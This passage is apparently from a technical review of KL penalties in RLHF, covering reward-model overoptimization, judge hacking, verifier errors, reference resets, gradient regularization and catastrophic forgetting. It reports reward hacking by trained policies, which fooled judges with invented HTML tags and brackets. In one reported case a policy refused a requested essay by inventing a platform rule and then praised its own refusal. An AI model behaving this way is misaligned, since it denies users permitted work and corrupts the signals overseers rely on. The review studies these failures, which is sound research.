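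These bounds give a sufficient amount of data, and a method might need far less. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows, however, that the plug-in method does have a weakness at small $\beta$. The setting is a sequential decision problem with an effective horizon of $H$ steps, random transitions, and data collected by the reference policy. Liu constructs cases in which the data cover the optimal policy well by the usual measure, but one state offers about $n/H$ actions, so most of those actions appear in the data rarely or never. When $\beta$ is below roughly $H/\log n$, the plug-in method can lose a constant fraction of the total attainable reward.

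Liu's pessimistic method keeps the KL term and does not fail in these cases. It first lowers each action's estimated value by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data. It then computes the policy from the lowered values with the usual closed-form formula.

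## Experiments on KL penalties and reward hacking

A KL penalty can improve the finished model just by slowing training, so that the run ends before the true reward falls. Stopping an unpenalized run earlier would have the same effect. The penalty does more than early stopping only if it leads to better policies than an unpenalized run reaches at any point. Researchers can check this by plotting true reward against KL divergence from the starting model for both runs. If the penalty only slows training, the penalized run follows the same curve but ends at a smaller divergence, whereas a penalty that leads to better policies raises the curve's peak.

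For exactly optimal policies, $\beta$ only determines where the policy stops along a fixed path. Training with PPO or a similar algorithm follows a different path, so finding out what the penalty does in practice requires experiments.

### Gold reward at a given distance

Asking people to rate a policy at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies with PPO or best-of-N. They defined the true reward as the gold score, which they could compute for any policy without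 asking people for ratings.

As optimization went on, the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two simple curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures the early improvement and $b$ measures how fast errors in the proxy overtake it. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, so a policy that keeps training loses its whole gain by the time its divergence reaches $e^2\approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

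Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning, so the peak was higher and came at a larger divergence. Policy size mattered much less: a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion parameters. The early rise distinguishes these runs from the catastrophic case in the theory of heavy-tailed errors, where optimization achieves nothing.

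Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs, but they varied it in one set, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with and without a penalty had about the same gold reward at the same KL divergence from the initial policy. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, an effect they compare to early stopping.

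The penalized policies had a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, which is expected because the objective trades proxy reward against divergence. But this extra proxy reward came with no measurable increase in gold reward.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without a KL penalty still used PPO's clipping, which slows divergence from the starting model. They don't know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

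Their curve suggests one way to raise the peak. Suppose a developer splits training into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the stages' distances sum to $d$, the final gold reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. They derived this gain from the fitted curve and did not test it.

Similar curves appear when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies the family of methods that includes DPO, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the best win rate available at a given divergence, but it didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

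### A sweep with a language model as judge

Many developers now replace the conventional reward model with a judge, a language model that grades responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the gold-model design to such judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, which graded responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades. Some of the fine-tuned judges reasoned in writing before grading, and others graded immediately.

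Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the top grade of 9 from their own judge, while their grades from the gold judge fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's grades peaked higher and fell later.

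Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the largest non-reasoning judge with KL penalty weights $\beta$ of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies hacked the judge in a similar way, and no weight gave a measurable improvement under the gold judge. The sweep covers only this combination of judge and policy, but its nonzero weights span a factor of 100, so a slightly mistuned $\beta$ is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

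The judge's training data may help explain the failure. On held-out responses, the 14B judge agreed closely with the gold judge, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Those responses, like the ones it trained on, came from a pool of language models. The original dataset also contained samples from a supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B, but Liu and colleagues excluded them so that the judges would generalize. The penalty therefore measured distance from a model whose outputs the judge had not trained on, which made $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a poor stand-in for $\mu$.

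The same experiments show that a gold score can miss reward hacking when the gold model and the proxy both fail to detect it. Policies trained on reasoning judges also earned high grades from the gold judge, but the researchers found hacking when they read the responses. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, one policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response the highest grade. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have prevented this behavior.

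### Mistakes the reference already makes

A policy can also hack a reward with answers that its reference sometimes gives. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) study verifiers, programs that give a reward of 1 to answers they accept and 0 to all others. If a verifier accepts both the correct answer and a wrong one, their rewards are equal, so the optimal policy gives them in the same ratio as the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. The verifier accepts more of the policy's answers than of the reference's, but the same share of the accepted answers is wrong.

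Ordinary training can change that share. Li and colleagues measured the change exactly by training a tiny transformer with 101,706 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The model had only 100 possible answers to each problem, so they could compute every probability. The verifier also accepted one designated wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted total.

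When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty cut the share of these answers to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97%. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs, and accuracy reached only 84%. The results differ because all the problems use the same weights. If an answer is accepted for one problem and rejected for the other 63, the updates from those 63 make it less likely everywhere, including on the problem where it is accepted. If it is accepted for every problem, no update makes it less likely. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect.

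A KL penalty removes the useful part of this process along with the harmful part. With a separate wrong answer for each problem, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 brought the share of wrong answers back to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. If 13% of accepted answers are wrong, accuracy can't exceed about 87% even when the verifier accepts everything. The remaining gap of about five points must come from answers the verifier rejects, because the penalty also keeps the policy producing some of them.

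The opposite can happen when many problems share a mistake. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, training with GRPO raised the share of wrong answers by 66 percentage points. A strong KL penalty should help there, since the optimum would hold the share near 13%. Li and colleagues say the penalty commits the model to the base model's mix, which helps only if training would otherwise reach a worse one.

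The benefit of leaving out the penalty also depends on careful tuning. At a learning rate ten times higher, the share of wrong answers grew even when each problem had its own wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 27.5%. The researchers planted the wrong answers during supervised training. Nobody has yet measured the effect in a full-sized language model, but the formula for the optimum applies to models of any size.

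### Strict offline training before online training

Some developers train a model offline on fixed preference data and then continue online, with a reward model scoring fresh responses. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a high $\beta$ in the offline stage, seemingly the safe choice, led to more reward hacking later.

Qwen3-14B was trained with DPO at $\beta$ = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about general chat responses. Each model was then trained online on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward. The true reward was the share of correct final answers. Hacking was measured by dividing the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, subtracting true from proxy, and adding up the positive differences over the run. This total rose with $\beta$,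 from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

They argue that a strict penalty lowers the policy's entropy, concentrating it on a narrow range of responses. In their account, the three reward models disagree about these responses, and online training exploits the disagreement.

The measurements give this account little support. Disagreement between the reward models rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. But entropy before online training was about 0.81 to 0.82 for all three models, and the strictest model gained a little entropy online. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two.

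The mathematical argument is also inconsistent, because the proposition states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises while the proof derives the opposite. The proof also omits the reference policy's contribution to the entropy, and once that is included, neither direction holds in general. In the earlier example, the reference gives A 90% and B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 1. The entropy is 0.33 nats at very high $\beta$. As $\beta$ decreases, the entropy rises to 0.69 nats, when the two responses are equally likely, and then falls toward zero.

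The experiment doesn't isolate the offline stage. Sahoo and colleagues made the online penalty proportional to the same $\beta$, so the strictest model also trained under a different online objective. The measure of hacking is also unreliable when a run happens to start with no correct answers. The formula then divides by about 0.0000001, which turns a later accuracy of 36% into roughly 3 million. The run with the lowest $\beta$ reached a gap of about −3 million, which fits this explanation. Because the total counts only positive gaps, such a run would show almost no hacking however it behaved.

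Even without these problems, three runs would be weak evidence, because three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The result is a reason to test whether strict offline training is safe, but it doesn't establish that a lower $\beta$ is safer.

### Replacing the reference with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested what happens when only the entropy part of the KL penalty remains, without the pull toward the reference. Their policies maximized

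$$r(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus and $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. Without the division by length, a policy could collect a larger bonus just by writing more.

They had a reason to expect this to work. SimPO, a popular relative of DPO, trains on fixed preference pairs without a reference model. They show that its loss follows from an entropy-regularized objective, plus length normalization and a required margin between the preferred and rejected responses. If entropy regularization was enough on fixed data, it might also be enough in online training.

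The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with reference summaries. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where training with a KL penalty was stable, the entropy-regularized models overoptimized quickly whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Lower learning rates gave mixed results. At $10^{-7}$, the 1B model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with $\alpha=0$, so the bonus wasn't the reason. The 2.8B model overoptimized at both $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$, and no setting beat the supervised model it started from. The 6.9B model was stable at $10^{-7}$. Each setting had a single run, so the 2.8B model's odd result could be due to chance.

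In the 1B runs, the entropy bonus grew when the policy overoptimized and shrank when training stayed stable. The closed-form solution suggests why entropy is a poor safeguard. Ignoring the length correction, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so every string has the same weight before the reward is applied. Most strings are gibberish, unlike the reward model's training data. With a KL penalty, the weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so gibberish needs a very large reward to become common.

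The 2.8B results also suggest that a KL penalty does more than slow training. The KL-regularized model trained well at a learning rate 20 times higher than the lowest one at which the entropy-regularized model failed, so lowering the learning rate alone didn't replace the reference model. The comparison doesn't settle whether early stopping could replace it, since an earlier checkpoint of the entropy-regularized run might have been better than the final one.

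### Gains that early stopping doesn't explain

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5 models to compare training with and without a KL penalty on several kinds of reward. On GSM8K, the reward came either from a program that checks the answer and its format or from a 1.5B language model acting as judge. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward came from a model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1-Nano, which also judged the finished policies. The table below gives accuracy on GSM8K and win rate against reference responses on AlpacaFarm, both as percentages. The last column shows results for a different penalty that the paper proposes.

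| Task and reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
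| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty helped most clearly when a judge scored the 1.5B policy's answers. The policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty, far below where it started, and reached 55.5% with it. Policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge could see the correct answer. When a program checked the answers instead, the reward was much harder to exploit, and the penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy by eight points. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty for rewards of this kind, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it.

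Early stopping could explain some of the gain with the judge. In the unpenalized 0.5B run, true accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept rising, so an earlier checkpoint would have been more accurate than the last.

The AlpacaFarm results are harder to explain that way, because all of those runs already used early stopping based on the training win rate. The KL penalty still added 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points at the three sizes. This is the best evidence here that the penalty can lead to a better policy as well as delay a worse one. The evidence is limited because the researchers tuned the penalty strength at each size, which gave the KL runs more chances to do well than the unpenalized ones, and because they repeated the full pipeline only for the 1.5B model.

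Clipping may explain why Gao and colleagues found no such gain. Their unpenalized runs still used PPO's clipping, and the GRPO runs of Liu and colleagues also clipped their updates. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so clipping had no effect. Their unpenalized policies were therefore less restrained, and adding a KL penalty may have made more difference. The models, tasks and rewards also differed, and no experiment has varied clipping and the KL penalty together across these settings.

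### Resetting the reference

A KL penalty need not keep the same reference throughout training. In a reference reset, the current policy becomes the new reference after a set number of steps, and training continues from there. In theory this should be no different from lowering $\beta$. If each period reaches its optimum, the first produces a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The next multiplies that by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $i$ periods the policy is

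$$\pi_i(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,i\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a single run with weight $\beta/i$.

In practice, caution about uncertain rewards could be separated from staying close to the base model. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8B reward model as the gold standard. Resetting the reference model in the KL penalty raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Only Qwen2.5 1.5B did not improve, scoring 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. For Pythia 1B, they also tried different values of the penalty's weight, $\beta$, with a fixed reference model, but none matched the gold score achieved with resets. Reducing $\beta$ whenever the reward stopped improving didn't match it either.

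Since the optimal policies are the same, the advantage must come from how training proceeds. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and so did sharpness, measured as the largest drop in reward across 32 small random changes to the policy's weights. The reward model's error on the policy's current responses, measured against the gold model's preferences, also fell. Each new period therefore began from a policy on which the proxy was more accurate. On this account, a single run with a low $\beta$ climbs toward high proxy reward without the settling phases that lead to such policies.

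Resets changed DPO's win rate by less than two points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the effect is small because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. The drawbacks of resets are that they need many more gradient steps and remove the fixed limit on how far the policy can end up from its original reference.

### Gradient regularization

If the benefit of resets comes from flatter optima, a developer can aim for flatness directly. Gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and maximizes

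$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ here is the expected proxy reward, the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply it, the training program computes the gradient, moves the weights a small step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer toward flatter regions. This lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

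The argument connecting flatness to accuracy concerns pairs of similar responses. Suppose the true reward changes smoothly, so that two responses within a distance $\delta$ of each other differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy scores them more than $K$ apart, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs raise the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss above the lowest achievable value by at least

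$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that two responses drawn from the policy form such a pair. With $K=3$ and $L\delta=0.5$, the bound is about $0.22P$. A flat optimum limits $P$, and so removes this source of error.

The proof that flatness limits $P$ assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also doesn't cover errors that are flat. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated response C by 10 points. If it overrated everything resembling C by the same amount, the proxy would have no steep slope there for the penalty to act on. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favor such a region, though they didn't see this happen.

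Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all seven rows of the table. Its advantage was largest with the judge, the reward source that policies could fool most easily. In repeats of the 1.5B pipeline on AlpacaFarm with reward models of different accuracy, gradient regularization helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

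Gradient regularization is a form of caution about the reward that doesn't use distance from a reference. A policy can move far from its starting point as long as the proxy reward is flat where it ends up. The win rates and math scores measure how well this works on the trained tasks, but not whether the policy kept its other abilities.

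## Keeping pretrained abilities during reinforcement learning

Researchers check whether a policy kept its other abilities by testing it on skills that the reward does not measure. For example, they might train a model on customers' requests and compare its translations before and after training. They call the loss of old skills during new training catastrophic forgetting, and often call it an alignment tax when the new training is RLHF.

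### Adding pretraining text

InstructGPT lost ground on several public tests during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues responded with a variant of PPO called PPO-ptx, which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}[\log\pi(z)].$$

$D_{\text{pre}}$ is the distribution of pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. This term is the pretraining objective, so the policy continues to train on next-token prediction while it learns to earn reward.

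The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, each prompted with a few worked examples. DROP and SQuADv2 test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

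PPO-ptx recovered everything PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag, and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. It recovered less without worked examples. On DROP, PPO then scored 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2, both far below GPT-3. Most of that gap was already present in the supervised model, and adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning didn't close it.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the obvious alternative, a stronger KL penalty, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They set $\gamma$ to 0 and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, 100 times its default. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. Setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more restored both scores with little loss of reward, and a value of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

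In this comparison, even a strong KL penalty toward GPT-3 itself did not preserve GPT-3's abilities, so the failure can't have come from using a supervised reference that had already lost them.

A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which came from OpenAI's customers. If training damages the model's French, the penalty reflects this only when a customer's prompt exposes the damage. Pretraining text is far more varied. The pretraining term also measures divergence in the opposite direction. Apart from a constant, it equals $-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{pre}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the direction that heavily penalizes losing rare kinds of text. The experiment changed the data and the direction together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, though Ouyang and colleagues credit the data.

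A short calculation supports them. Suppose an old task is scored between 0 and $B$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating KL divergence to differences in probability, limits the fall in the average score to

$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old task}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

If the score runs from 0 to 1 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. This guarantee holds only if the divergence is measured on the old task's prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a token-by-token bound of this kind and notes that the usual penalty, computed on the current task, can prevent forgetting only when the new data resemble the old. Penalizing the divergence on the old task requires its prompts and fresh text from the old policy, which are hard to get when the "old task" is everything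 the model learned in pretraining.

The KL penalty was still needed after the developers added pretraining text. Labelers gave poor ratings to policies trained at $\beta=0$ and at $\beta=2$, and the best ratings came at about 0.01 to 0.02. The developers therefore needed both weights, and they chose $\gamma$ by how well the model kept its old skills and $\beta$ by how much people liked its responses. The extra text doubled the training time, and the model still forgot some of what it had learned. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for twice as long as usual, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

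### Averaging the weights

A cheaper method leaves the training alone and changes the model afterwards. If $\theta_0$ stands for the model's weights before RLHF and $\theta$ for its weights after, the developer uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this simple average with a range of other remedies. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on instructions and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round the model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

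Every remedy they tried reduced the tax but also lowered reward. Averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others, which included early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and low-rank adaptation (training a small set of added weights). They also ran PPO with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Stronger penalties preserved more of the pretrained abilities, but averaging preserved much more at a given reward.

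Averaging did better than replaying pretraining text on common sense and translation, and worse only on reading comprehension. The replayed text was up to four times the size of the RLHF data but only about 0.03% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data. Lin and colleagues suspect that such a small sample left some abilities underrepresented. InstructGPT's better results with pretraining text don't contradict this, since the models, the training algorithm and the weight on the text all differed.

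To explain why averaging two models' weights can work, Lin and colleagues analyze a simplified classifier in which each model relies on many weak features, any of which can fail. If the two models use different features for similar tasks, the average draws on both sets, and the features are less likely to fail together. This benefit disappears if the models use the same features. Different tasks probably have most in common in a network's early layers, which handle things like word meaning. Averaging only the first 8 of 26 layers improved both the reward and the test scores.

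They then let $\alpha$ differ between the early, middle and late layers, keeping its mean fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The gains are small, but they require no reinforcement learning, and a developer can try several values of $\alpha$ on a finished model. Because $\theta_0$ is the instruction-tuned model, averaging can't restore abilities that instruction tuning had already removed.

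### Why learning from one's own answers forgets less

Reinforcement learning often damages pretrained abilities less than these remedies imply, even without a KL penalty. It is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually trains on answers from other sources.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions and software tool use, with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and tried dozens of settings for each. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$) and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For the supervised runs in math and science, stronger models wrote the answers. The trained models were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, instruction following and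 coding. Scores on these barely changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached the same skill level only with substantial forgetting.

They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods and settled on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before this round of training. They measured it on prompts from the new task, so they could predict forgetting without data from the old tasks.

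The strongest evidence comes from a toy problem. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as a label for an even one. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across roughly 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. In the toy problem, the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which the RLHF penalty uses, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

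For the toy problem, the researchers could also compute the labels that would make the network fully accurate with the smallest possible divergence from the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. If that result carries over to other settings, reinforcement learning preserves old skills only because it tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

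Suppose a model solves a problem by method P 30% of the time and by method Q 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling leaves P at 75% and Q at 25%, with a divergence from the original model of $\ln(1/0.4)\approx 0.92$ nats. This is the closest to the original of all policies that are always right. A teacher who always uses method Q is also always right, but imitating that teacher gives a divergence of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully correct policy, provided that each round of training fits the filtered answers almost exactly and the set of possible policies has a convenient geometry. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally have that geometry.

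Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the trained task and "drop" is the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. IFEval tests instruction following, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Model and trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
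|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The other tasks included competition math and two safety tests. The same pattern appeared in conversation. Llama 3.1 8B started with a 41.6% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses. After training on Countdown, its win rate was 42.0% with GRPO and 0.0% with supervised fine-tuning.

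These GRPO runs had a KL penalty of 0.05. Chen and colleagues repeated them without the penalty and found a similar balance of gain and drop, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. The penalty therefore explains little of the advantage, and the source of the data explains more. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting, but there was little or no forgetting when the researchers collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Collecting answers once per pass is also more efficient than full reinforcement learning.

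Their explanation starts from a puzzle. One would expect reinforcement learning to forget more than supervised fine-tuning, because supervised fine-tuning minimizes the KL divergence in the direction that penalizes lost coverage, while reinforcement learning minimizes it in the other direction.

Chen and colleagues simulated supervised training and reinforcement learning with bell curves. The target had an old peak for existing knowledge and a new peak for the task. When the policy was a single bell curve over the old peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting, with the policy losing 0.70 of its overlap with that peak against 0.64 under supervised training. When the policy had two peaks, supervised training moved probability away from the old peak to cover the new one and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reinforcement learning moved the policy's spare peak towards the new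 one and left the old one almost intact. A language model with many separate skills is plausibly more like the two-peaked policy. But when the researchers moved the new peak further away, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

### Objections to the KL account

Shenfeld and colleagues present the link between KL divergence and forgetting as an empirical law. Chen and colleagues found a much weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across their own models, methods and tasks, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14 points on other tasks after supervised training on MMLU, at a divergence of 3.0, but less than 1 point after GRPO on Countdown, at a divergence of 34.9. Divergences measured on different prompts evidently don't share a common scale, so the law can only be used for comparisons within one task. Chen and colleagues also estimated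 each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise.

Later studies also disagree about whether forgetting grows with divergence. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favor those that raise the reward. Old skills declined as the divergence grew under evolution strategies, but the paper reports no association between the two under GRPO. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) takes models trained for safety with GRPO and fine-tunes them on grade-school math. Both safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently once the divergence reached about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such benefit when they repeated their supervised science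 runs with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The divergence in outputs may reflect changes inside the network. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reinforcement learning preserved a larger share of the original circuits than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly.

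That slower learning raises the possibility that supervised fine-tuning forgets more because developers train it more aggressively. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues this, reporting that plain supervised fine-tuning can also learn without much forgetting if the developer picks hyperparameters for retention as well as gain. It concludes that on-policy data may not be what reduces forgetting. The earlier studies did vary their settings. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the new skill short of its target, even with more training. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, tried no supervised learning rate below $10^{-5}$ for their language models, so their comparison may have missed supervised runs that forget less. On-policy data has a well-supported advantage at ordinary settings, but the size of its advantage over carefully tuned supervised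 training is unsettled.

Evidence from control tasks is also mixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trains robot models on a sequence of tasks and finds little forgetting with reinforcement learning, but finds that forgetting returns with supervised fine-tuning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an older, contrary result from Baker and colleagues (2022), whose Video PreTraining model learned to play Minecraft from videos. Without a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, reinforcement learning made some progress and then collapsed, which Baker and colleagues attributed to forgetting. A policy that must complete a long chain of steps can lose a skill needed late in the chain before it has earned any reward for using it. A KL penalty can protect that skill, but on-policy data can't because the policy isn't using the skill yet.

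### Reasoning models and the KL term

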